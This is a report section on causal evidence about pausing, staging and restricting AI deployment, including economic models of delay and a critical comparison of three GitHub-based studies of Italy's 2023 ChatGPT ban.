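# Causal evidence on pausing, staging and restricting the deployment of AI systems

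## What counts as a pause or restriction, and what a causal claim requires

Pausing, staging and restricting deployment are ways of limiting who can use an artificial intelligence (AI) system, when they can use it, or for what. Deployment means putting a trained system to use, either by offering it to the public or by running it inside the company that built it. Developers and governments have limited deployment since at least 2019, and much more often since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Supporters expect these measures to prevent harm or buy time for safety work, while critics expect them to deprive people of a useful tool and send business to competitors. These are causal claims about what a restriction changed, so testing them requires some estimate of what would have happened without it.

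### The interventions

A *deployment pause* is a temporary stop to releasing or operating an existing system. A *development pause* is a temporary stop to training or improving a system, and earlier systems may stay on sale.

Press reports sometimes confuse deployment pauses with development pauses. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay announcing several measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presented them as a six-week delay to the public release of the company's latest model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, described two separate decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones), and it had moved the early training of its next model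 from November to January, which accounts for the six weeks. The passage that CyberScoop quotes from the essay supports the second reading, since Amodei ties the release pause to the quality of the company's misuse classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests) and gives no number of weeks. The release pause is a deployment pause and affects customers immediately, while the training delay is a development pause and affects them only if it delays their access to a later model.

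Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for slowing down instead. He is writing about the field as a whole, but under the definition used here, postponing one training run by six weeks is still a development pause for that model.

In this report, *withdrawal* means removing a system from users who already had access to it. In the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "withdrawal" covers measures that keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" covers taking a system out of service or disabling its use. Our term is therefore closer to an EU recall. A withdrawal that later ends is also a deployment pause, and Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was both.

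*Staged release* widens access in steps, by model size, features or number of users, with checks between the steps. *Trusted access* opens a model, or its riskier functions, only to vetted users. A *use restriction* blocks one function, purpose or group of users while the system stays available. Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a model it has just trained to research future models. This is an unusual use restriction because the developer is restricting itself.

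Real measures often combine these types. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sort a developer's options into limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities and use cases, plus full shutdown, and they expect developers to combine them. For example, a company might let only outside auditors retrain a model for special tasks. Frequency limits, such as a cap on prompts per hour, restrict how much people use a system without excluding anyone. They also note that nearly all of these tools depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Once people can download a model, its developer can hardly withdraw it. *Leakage* is continued use despite a restriction, either by circumventing it or by switching to a substitute.

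The table lists nine episodes that later sections examine.

| Episode | Start | Who decided | Restriction | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a text generator | February 2019 | OpenAI | Larger versions of the model (staged release) | About nine months |
| Galactica, a science chatbot | November 2022 | Meta | Public demonstration (withdrawal) | Permanent, after three days online |
| ChatGPT in Italy | March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority | The whole service (deployment pause) | About four weeks |
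| Gemini image generator | February 2024 | Google | Pictures of people (use restriction) | About six months, then a partial return |
| Meta AI assistant in the EU | June 2024 | Meta, after a request from Ireland's data protection regulator | Launch (deployment pause) | About nine months |
| Character.AI companion chatbots | November 2025 | Character.AI | Open-ended chat for under-18s (use restriction) | No end date |
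| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | Anthropic | General release (trusted access) | About four months |
| New Anthropic frontier models | Disclosed November 2026 | Anthropic | General release (deployment pause) | Until misuse classifiers improve |
| Anthropic's next model | November 2026 | Anthropic | Start of training (development pause) | At least six weeks |

Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that the four-month figure for Mythos is Amodei's own. The release pause disclosed in November 2026 also left models available. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article from techtrenches.dev, notes that Anthropic had released two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

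### Four outcomes

The first thing a restriction can change is what users get from the system, and any reduction is called *benefits lost*. O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to break applications that other companies have built on a model, with possible economic damage and even deaths in some industries. Most restrictions have milder effects, and researchers have to choose how to measure them. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, warn that evaluators tend to use whatever a digital platform already records, and ask them to explain how such a figure relates to people's welfare. For example, a drop in prompts after a ban could mean that people lost hours of work, or that they went back to a search engine and barely noticed.

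*Harms averted* are harder to count because they are events that did not happen. Fraud and leaks of personal data are common enough that a reduction can show up in the data. Catastrophic misuse is so rare that there may be no cases with or without the restriction, in which case a few months of data provide almost no evidence about whether the restriction reduced the risk.

The third outcome is *safety work done in the time gained*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives this as a main reason for slowing down, arguing that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities. Only work that the developer would otherwise have done later or not at all counts as an effect of the delay. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic's staff have repaired over 18,000 security flaws in the company's own systems. That total includes any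 flaws Anthropic would have fixed on its old schedule, so it is not an estimate of what the delay achieved.

*Gains to rivals* include customers, revenue and technical lead. Their likely size depends on how long a restriction lasts compared with the gap between competitors. According to Mathur, Amodei puts that gap at a few months among the leading American companies and generally six to twelve months between American and Chinese models. A good rival product reduces the loss to users, but it may also continue the harm.

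### The counterfactual

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without it. Nobody observes the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. The easiest method is to assume that things would have stayed as they were, but this can give an estimate with the wrong sign.

Suppose a government blocks a chatbot at the end of March because fraudsters use it to write convincing emails. Police recorded 130 email frauds in January, 120 in February and 110 in March, then 105, 100 and 95 in the three months after the block. Fraud was already falling by ten a month. Had that continued, the three months after the block would have brought 100, 90 and 80 frauds, an average of 90, but the actual average was 100. Measured against the trend, the block added ten frauds a month, perhaps because potential victims had been using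 the chatbot to check suspicious messages. A simple before-and-after comparison would instead suggest that the block prevented 20 frauds a month, because the monthly average fell from 120 to 100.

Wilder and Zhou illustrate the same pattern for an organisation that introduces an AI system. Average outcomes improve after the launch, but less than they would have if the earlier trend had continued. An *interrupted time series* extends the earlier trend and compares it with what happened. The method is attractive because it needs no comparison group, but it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued, and its estimate of the restriction's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same month.

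Restrictions are especially prone to this kind of bad timing. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance that a dangerous incident or a surge in misuse will trigger a restriction. This is sensible for safety, but it makes the effect of a restriction harder to measure. A count of incidents or misuse that has just spiked will often fall without any intervention, and the fall then looks like an effect of the restriction.

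When a developer delays its own system, outsiders may not be able to see even the original schedule. According to techtrenches.dev, nobody outside Anthropic saw the November training date before the company moved it, so no outsider can check how long the delay was. The same article accepts that something probably did move, because Anthropic had described a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The filing is some evidence that the pause was real, but it is not an independent measure of its length.

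### Comparison groups

*Difference-in-differences* uses an unaffected group to estimate the counterfactual. The researcher takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the unaffected group over the same period:

Effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose a neighbouring country never blocked the chatbot, and its average fell from 90 frauds a month to 60 over the same two quarters. If the blocked country would have had the same fall of 30 without the block, its average would have gone from 120 to 90. It actually went to 100, so the estimate is again ten extra frauds a month: (100 − 120) − (60 − 90) = +10.

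The comparison relies on the *parallel-trends assumption* that, without the restriction, the affected group's outcome would have changed by as much as the unaffected group's did. The two countries can still have different levels of fraud. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the restriction. In the example, they did if the neighbour recorded 100, 90 and 80 frauds in the first quarter, because fraud would have fallen by ten a month in both countries. This supports the assumption but cannot prove it, because the assumption is about the months after the block.

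Suppose the decline was slowing in both countries, and the neighbour's banks brought in a new payment check in April that stopped 15 frauds a month. Without the check, the neighbour's monthly frauds would have fallen from 90 to 75. Applying that same fall of 15 to the blocked country gives a counterfactual of 120 − 15 = 105, so the block prevented five frauds a month. The four numbers in the formula are unchanged, but the correct answer has the opposite sign.

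*Synthetic control* is an alternative when there are several unaffected units but none is a close match. The researcher builds a weighted mix of them that tracks the affected unit before the event, usually with weights that are zero or positive and add up to one. The estimated effect is the gap between the affected unit and the mix after the event. Suppose the example also includes a larger country, with 160, 150 and 140 frauds in the three months of the first quarter. Half of that country plus half of the neighbour gives 130, 120 and 110, which matches the blocked country exactly. If the larger country then averages 140 frauds a month in the second quarter, the mix averages (140 + 60) ÷ 2 = 100. The blocked country also averaged 100, so the estimated effect is now zero.

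A perfect match over the three months before a block is weak evidence that the gap would have stayed at zero without it, because many mixtures of unaffected countries can fit a short record by chance. A longer record makes the match more convincing. Researchers also apply the procedure to each unaffected country in turn, as if it had imposed a block. If these countries show similarly large gaps, the gap in the blocked country is weak evidence that the block had an effect.

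Both methods need units that the restriction did not affect, and a developer's worldwide pause leaves few of them. A rival's product may be a poor comparison because the pause may change the rival's results too. If 100 customers leave the paused product and all of them join the rival, difference-in-differences gives −100 − 100 = −200, twice the true loss. The population in the data can also change, so Wilder and Zhou ask evaluators to report such changes along with earlier trends. After a national ban, for example, the users who still appear in the data may be mostly the determined ones.

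### Everyone covered, and those who lost access

A ban covers a whole population, but only some people in it stop using the banned tool. Suppose a chatbot ban covers 1,000 office workers, of whom 400 used the chatbot. Of those, 240 keep using it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from abroad, and 160 stop. If average output across all 1,000 falls by 0.8%, that is the effect on everyone covered, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. If the entire fall came from the 16% of workers who stopped, their own output fell by 0.8 ÷ 0.16 = 5%.

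The two figures measure different things. A government weighing up a ban needs the 0.8%, because leakage is part of what its ban will do. The 5% is closer to what access is worth to those who lost it, but it assumes that the ban affected nobody else. If using a VPN reduced the output of each of the 240 circumventers by 1%, they would account for 0.24 points of the average fall, and the loss to the 160 would be 0.56 ÷ 0.16 = 3.5%. The 160 are also unlikely to be typical users, because people who value a tool most have the most reason to get round a ban. The loss among the 160 may therefore understate the chatbot's average value to all 400.

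The second figure is harder to obtain under staged release and trusted access, because nobody outside the approved group has been able to use the model and researchers cannot tell which outsiders would have used it.

The share of users who lose access can also depend on the outcome being studied. Criminals may try harder than office workers to get round a block, in which case an estimate based on leakage among ordinary users will overstate the harm averted.

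## What economic models say about delaying a risky technology

Economists have studied delay with models that assume how a new technology helps people, how it might harm them and how the harm would be discovered. They then work out which release schedule would do the most good under those assumptions. The models help to interpret evidence because they identify the facts that would make a delay worthwhile, but they do not measure the effect of any delay, even when economists use realistic numbers.

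### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event called a disaster in the model. The damage from misuse is proportional to the technology's capability. Some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. For example, schools may be unable to remove ChatGPT after learning that it harms pupils. People learn about the risk by waiting, because a disaster, if one is coming, arrives at a fixed average rate however many sectors have switched. Each year without a disaster therefore makes the technology look safer.

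A sector should switch once a year's gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the rule is:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the yearly output of the new and old technologies, which grow at rates g_N and g_O. The new technology is dangerous with probability μ, in which case a disaster arrives at yearly rate λ. The chance that a sector gets stuck is η, and the bracket is a stuck sector's permanent loss, with future years discounted at rate ρ. Damage, δ, is a multiple of the new technology's output.

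In the numerical example, μ is 20%, λ is 5%, η is 50%, ρ is 4% and g_O is 2%. The chance of a disaster in the coming year is μλ, or 1%. In the least harmful sector, damage would exactly cancel output (δ = 1). The chance that a disaster in the coming year leaves this sector stuck is 1% × η, or 0.5%. A stuck sector loses old output worth 50 years of production (1/(ρ − g_O)), so the expected loss is 0.5% × 50, or 25% of a year's output. The sector should switch immediately only if the new technology is already at least 25% better. In the most harmful sector, damage is five times output, and no advantage would justify switching in the first year. That sector has to wait until years without a disaster have lowered μ.

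The best path is therefore gradual, with the riskiest sectors last. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good, so waiting loses nothing at first. Under the rule above, the first sector switches after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. Faster growth makes early adoption more attractive but delays adoption in the harmful sectors, because the potential damage grows too. When damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

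Private firms switch to the new technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but regulators would need detailed knowledge of each sector's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets firms in low-harm sectors choose when to adopt the technology and bans it in the other sectors until a set date. They prove that some version of this temporary use restriction is better than no regulation. Their model does not cover development pauses, because it assumes the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it.

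### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that people learn about AI's harms by using it. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering that AI is harmful equals the share of full adoption reached in the first, so people learn nothing if nobody uses AI in that period.

In a hypothetical example, full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, but there is a 30% chance that AI is harmful and causes damage of 4 per period. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without further information, full use loses 0.2 per period on average (1 − 0.3 × 4), so a planner would never start.

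Now suppose that full use for one period reveals whether the system is safe, and that the planner can then withdraw it. The first period brings an expected loss of 0.2. There is a 70% chance that the system proves safe and stays in use, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Immediate release is therefore worth 0.43, while waiting is worth nothing because the planner faces the same expected loss a period later. If laboratory tests during the wait could reveal just as reliably whether the system is safe, waiting would be worth 0.63, more than immediate release.

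The two sides of this example differ only in where information comes from, and Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman on the same point. They assume that the speed of learning doesn't depend on use, while he assumes that it is proportional to use. In his model with reversible use, the planner releases the technology fully if the probability of harm is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and β the weight on the second period. (His draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the inequality in its proof gives a plus.) With the numbers above, the cutoff is 39%, compared with 25% when learning is impossible.

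Whether use can be undone also matters. The table compares first-period use in Gans's model with first-period use when nobody can learn anything.

| Situation | Learning only through use | Learning without use |
|---|---|---|
| Use can be undone | More use | No change |
| Use cannot be undone, planner expects net benefit | Less use | Less use |
| Use cannot be undone, planner expects net harm | More use, unless harm is very likely | No change |

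The two kinds of learning support the same choice only in the middle row. In the bottom row, a limited release can be best. With the invented numbers, but a 27% chance of harm and use that can't be reversed, the planner does best to release at a little under half of full scale. This resembles a staged release, which provides information while limiting how much use becomes permanent.

Whether people can learn about a harm before deployment depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works where test conditions resemble real ones, as they do for medicines. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Harms in schools may be both hard to assess in advance and hard to reverse, since Acemoglu and Lensman use schools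 to illustrate irreversibility. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans calls for small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. Acemoglu and Lensman mention experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future work, since early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning at once. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back. It may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. They prove that a cap on scale that moves as evidence arrives gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows or wants. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never want to abandon later. A pause is the special case in which the cap stays fixed for a while. The result also holds when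 time allows people to reduce the danger as well as learn about it. The proof gives the form of the policy, but the right speed depends on how quickly evidence arrives, which has to be estimated outside the model.

### When the harm is extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should run an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might end humanity. He estimates that Americans today value a year of life at about six years' consumption. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth running. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, so society should stop immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

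People value life more as they get richer, so even if AI carries only a 1% annual risk of extinction, it eventually becomes best to stop running it. The best time to stop depends on how quickly the gains from extra consumption shrink as people get richer. If they shrink slowly (logarithmic utility), the best choice in the model is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes survivors 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a common alternative assumption, that wellbeing has an upper limit, the best choice is to run it for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

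In this basic version, nothing improves while the AI is off, so the model can justify stopping but never a temporary pause. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, lets safety improve during a pause. An August 2025 update reports a coding error in the original results, and the corrected code produces pauses longer than zero for some parameter values.

Jones notes that people could rationally accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) builds on this possibility by assuming that a successful launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching then lengthens the average life of people now alive if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any chance of extinction x below 97%. The threshold is this high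 mainly because of the 1,400-year assumption. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When safety can improve, a delay may be worthwhile at much lower risks. With a 20% risk, launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years of life. About 2.5% of people die during a year's wait, so the wait is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about two percentage points. If safety work is very slow, waiting never reduces the risk fast enough, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes too small to justify more waiting. For most of the values Bostrom tries, the best delay is under ten years.

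He then separates the time needed to build the system from any pause before deploying it. He assumes that safety work would speed up sharply once researchers had the real system to study, and then slow down again. Studying the finished system is a third source of learning, and it requires access for researchers but not for the public. Under his assumption, the best plan often includes a deployment pause of months or a few years, and in several scenarios it also includes developing the system faster. No data support the assumed burst of progress, and without it the case for building faster to reach the pause sooner disappears.

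Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He says very long delays can be optimal for someone who also counts future generations, if waiting lowers the risk of extinction. Among people alive today, the old and the ill have reason to prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

### A break-even calculation

The same reasoning applies to ordinary release decisions, where the numbers are less extreme than for extinction risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is considering delaying a new model by three months. The model would bring its users benefits worth €15 million a month. There is a 2% chance that criminals would use it for an attack costing €6 billion, so the expected harm is €120 million. Three more months of testing would let the developer halve the expected harm.

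Leakage to rival models reduces both the losses and the benefits from a delay. Suppose 20% of ordinary users would switch to a rival's model during the delay and lose nothing, and 20% of the expected attacks would also move there, where the developer's repairs have no effect.

Harm averted = 50% × 2% × €6 billion × 80% = €48 million

Benefits lost = €15 million × 3 × 80% = €36 million

The delay is worth €12 million. The table shows how far each input would have to change, with the others held constant, for the delay to break even.

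| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit lost per month | €15 million | €20 million |
| Chance of the attack | 2% | 1.5% |
| Cost of the attack | €6 billion | €4.5 billion |
| Share of the harm that the delay lets the developer fix | 50% | 37.5% |
| Leakage among ordinary users | 20% | None |
| Leakage among attackers | 20% | 40% |

The chance of the attack is the input most likely to change the conclusion. Lowering it from 2% to 1.5% is enough to eliminate the delay's net benefit, and estimates for an event that has never happened can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The delay costs €36 million, and it would avert €4.8 million of harm if the chance is 0.2% or €480 million if it is 20%.

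Leakage matters less if it is equal among attackers and ordinary users, because it then reduces the delay's costs and benefits by the same proportion. The delay fails when attackers switch to alternatives much more readily than ordinary users do.

The disagreement about learning affects estimates of the share that the developer can fix. If the dangerous faults show up only when the public uses the model, three months of testing might fix very little, and a share near zero would mean losing €36 million for almost no benefit. If testers can find the faults before release, 50% could be realistic.

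### What the models need from data

The benefit lost per month is the easiest of these quantities to estimate, because researchers can compare people with and without access. Researchers have measured evasion by ordinary users during Italy's 2023 ban, but the calculation also requires an estimate of leakage among attackers, who have reason to hide it. The faster rivals catch up, the more leakage grows during a long delay.

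Records of when and how developers found each fault would help estimate the share that a delay would fix. Faults found in testing before release support the assumption that developers learn by waiting. Faults found only after release support Gans's argument that they learn from use, unless longer testing would have found those faults too.

The probability of an attack that has never happened has to come from expert judgement, and a calculation that uses it should include results for a wide range of probabilities.

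The models' results also depend on how often people can go back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors would be unable to stop using the new one after a disaster. Researchers could replace this assumption with an estimate, using records of how many schools or firms returned to their old methods after a withdrawal and how long that took.

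## Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and its conflicting estimates

In spring 2023, Italy's residents lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks while the rest of the European Union (EU) kept it, which gave researchers a rare chance to estimate what users lose during a pause. Three studies of Italian programmers reached very different results. One found that output halved for two days, another found that output rose among less experienced programmers, and the latest found that output fell by 6.4%.

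### The ban

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the ban came about. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a fault had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to limit its processing of personal data from people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it was complying and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. On 31 March OpenAI blocked access from internet addresses in Italy.

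The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI added an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

The ban suits causal research better than most restrictions do, because the authority acted over privacy and not in response to any change in Italian productivity. Hardly anyone expected the order, so firms and programmers had no time to prepare. But the ban affected only one country, so a study can mistake the effects of other events in Italy that April for effects of the ban.

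GitHub Copilot, a paid assistant that completes code as a programmer types, kept working in Italy during the ban. Other companies' chatbots were harder to reach. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) dates the European launch of Google's Bard to July 2023 and of Anthropic's Claude to May 2024. Its check for substitutes covers only Bard, Claude and Meta's Llama, so it does not rule out lesser-known ones.

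### Three estimates from GitHub

All three studies of programmers use data from GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. GitHub timestamps every action. A *commit* saves a change to the code, a *pull request* proposes a change for others to accept, and a *release* publishes a version for people to download. Anyone can see these actions in public projects, and many users list their country in their profile. Each study uses difference-in-differences, with users in countries that kept ChatGPT as the comparison group.

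*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) contains the earliest estimate, finished on 20 April while the ban was still in force. It compares the activity of 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France on the Monday and Tuesday before the ban (27 and 28 March) and after it began (3 and 4 April). The preferred outcome is whether a user published at least one release on a given day. Users who listed a company or other organisation published releases on about 2.4% of days. The ban lowered that figure by 1.2 percentage points, the reported fall of about 50%.

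That fall is based on very few releases. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, which gives about 1,900 user-days over the two days after the ban. At the usual rate, they would have published releases on about 46 of those user-days, and the estimate amounts to about 23 missing releases. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 9% to a fall of 91%. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, and no measure did among users without an organisation. In the following working days, the difference in releases was close to zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers had lost time looking for ways round the ban.

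Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group and compared the four working days before the ban (27–30 March) with four after it (3–6 April). The main outcome was whether a user did anything productive on a given day, such as saving a change, publishing a release or closing a bug report. They found no significant effect on this measure across all users.

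Among users who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, the chance of a productive day rose 1.9 percentage points from 23.4%, or about 8%. Kreitmeir and Raschky put the gain at roughly 10% for the first two working days. These users also had more of their pull requests accepted. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer bug reports.

A ban could help beginners if ChatGPT had been misleading them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test of ChatGPT on 517 programming questions in which 52% of its answers were wrong and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Experienced programmers may spot a faulty answer quickly, while beginners may build on it and spend hours finding the mistake. ChatGPT may also have been a distraction. The GitHub data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations because they don't show who used ChatGPT.

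The evidence for a gain in output is also weak. A study that tests many outcomes in several groups will find some apparent effects by chance. When Kreitmeir and Raschky corrected for this, the probability of a rise this large if there were no real effect was 9% to 18%, depending on how output was defined. The rise in accepted pull requests remained statistically significant after the correction.

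Bonabi and colleagues studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They counted each user's new projects, commits and pull requests per week and matched Italian users with similar French and Portuguese ones. During the ban, Italian users' count fell by 6.4%, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 10%. An average Italian user recorded 5.9 of these actions a week, so the loss was about 0.4 a week, or 1.5 over the ban. The quarter who had joined GitHub most recently lost 15%, while the more established groups had no significant loss.

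| Study | Users | Comparison countries | Period compared | Outcome | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Any release that day | −50% among users with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | 36,358 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | Any productive action that day | None overall; about +8% to +10% for newer accounts |
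| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Number of actions per week | −6.4% overall; −15% for the newest quarter |

Bonabi and colleagues also report effects on learning and cooperation. Users took up 8.4% fewer programming languages that were new to them during the ban, though this effect is only weakly significant. The study measures knowledge sharing by counting bug reports, discussions and reviews of other people's code. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban but was 9.6% higher in the four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Bonabi and colleagues interpret the increase as a benefit of access, which may have freed time for helping others.

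However, the 9.6% rise is measured against the weeks before the ban, when Italians also had ChatGPT, so access alone cannot explain it. Most of the evidence for the rise comes from the third week after ChatGPT returned, the only one of the four weeks with a significant increase. Something else may have changed in Italy or in the comparison countries that week.

### Why the estimates have opposite signs

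Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to judge software development, which proceeds in cycles of writing, testing and feedback. Yet they found a fall of 8.7% in the first week of the ban, larger than their estimate for all four weeks. That week, 1 to 7 April, included all four days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found gains or no effect. The length of the period studied after the ban therefore can't explain why the estimates have opposite signs.

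Yes-or-no outcomes and counts can move in opposite directions. Suppose a ban affects ten programmers. Before it, one makes 50 commits, three make one each and six make none. After it, the first makes 40, five others make one each and four make none. Total commits fall from 53 to 45, or 15%, but the share of programmers who make any commits rises from 40% to 60%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky checked for this in 2024 by replacing their yes-or-no outcomes with counts, and newer accounts still showed a gain. But they used the logarithm of one plus the count, which gives little weight to changes among very busy users. In the example, the average of this logarithm also rises, from 0.60 to 0.72. Bonabi and colleagues estimated the change in the number of actions itself, so a fall among the busiest users affects their result much more. The type of outcome is therefore a less likely explanation for the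 disagreement, but the check does not rule it out.

In 2024, Kreitmeir and Raschky combined releases with other actions and did not report them separately, so their published results don't show whether the 50% fall in releases held in the larger sample.

Easter is a bigger problem for the 2024 gain. The ban began nine days before Easter Sunday, when Italians may change their working habits differently from other Europeans. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested this by running the same comparison for the week before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed. That week, the chance of a productive day among newer Italian accounts rose by 1.6 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, compared with 1.9 points in the week after the ban. The 2022 result was not statistically significant, which they found reassuring, but that sample was less than half as large, so the test could easily have missed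 a real Easter effect.

Subtracting the 2022 figure from the 2023 figure leaves a gain of 0.3 percentage points. If the two estimates are independent, the confidence interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3 points, or from a 16% fall to a 19% rise. Once adjusted for Easter, the four-day comparison is too imprecise to distinguish a moderate gain from a moderate loss.

The rise in accepted pull requests has a similar weakness. In another test, Kreitmeir and Raschky pretended that the ban had begun a week early. They found that newer Italian accounts fell 0.6 points behind the comparison countries on this measure in the last week before the real ban. These accounts gained 1.2 points after the ban began, so up to half of the gain could be a recovery from an unusually poor week. The eight-week baseline that Bonabi and colleagues used is less sensitive to a single odd week.

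The choice of comparison countries matters because their holidays differ. The last day of the 2024 comparison, 6 April, was Maundy Thursday, a public holiday in most Spanish regions. Spanish programmers who took the day off would have made Italians look busier. Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they dropped each comparison country in turn, so Spain cannot fully explain the results.

Holidays may also have affected the later study. Bonabi and colleagues found losses of 8% and 7% in the first and fourth weeks of the ban, but only 3% and 1% in the second and third. The fourth week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. They adjusted for the number of working days, but this does not account for Italians who also took the Monday off to make a long weekend. The weekly figures are too imprecise to show whether this happened.

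The studies also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's less experienced group is half of their 2024 sample and includes accounts up to six years old, while the novices in *Beyond Code* are the newest quarter. Many people must belong to both groups, yet the estimates are +8% and −15%. Neither team has published an estimate for the other's sample or comparison countries. GitHub's records are public, so someone could run both methods on one set of users and see which choice reverses the sign.

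A larger sample would not remove the uncertainty of having only one affected country. All three studies calculate their margins of error as if each programmer were separate evidence about the ban, but Italian programmers share the same holidays, news and business conditions. An unrelated event that reduced activity across Italy in April would also produce a precise and statistically significant fall. None of the three studies reports the usual check of repeating the analysis as if each comparison country had imposed the ban. Outages of AI services, by contrast, recur, so researchers can average over many of them.

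The 50% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the ban's effect, and its authors have replaced it. The 6.4% fall is the best-supported estimate because it covers the whole ban and uses a long baseline and the largest sample. But its true margin of error is wider than the published one and could include zero.

### Circumvention and dilution

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a version of synthetic control to compare Google searches in Italy with those in other EU countries. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, search interest in VPNs was 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale, and it averaged 21 points higher over the working week. They also examined Tor, a free network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using its ordinary entry points hardly changed, but the number using unlisted ones,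 which are harder for websites to block, rose by about 9%.

These figures show that people reacted to the ban, but not how many of them reached ChatGPT. The data cover all internet users, not just programmers, and someone who searches for a VPN may never install one. The extra searches faded within days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. The searches don't show how many people kept using a VPN, and Kreitmeir and Raschky could not obtain daily data on this.

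People could probably get around the ban more easily at home than at work. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs on their networks, and Bertomeu and colleagues say the same of listed companies. They add that many open-source programmers work for themselves or for small firms with fewer restrictions. Estimates from GitHub may therefore be a poor guide to how the ban affected office workers using company computers.

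In 2024 Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Bard and Claude had remained accessible during the ban. The launch dates in *Beyond Code* contradict this, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same July date for Bard. If those dates are right, Italians would have needed a VPN to switch to either chatbot, and the same VPN could have let them keep using ChatGPT.

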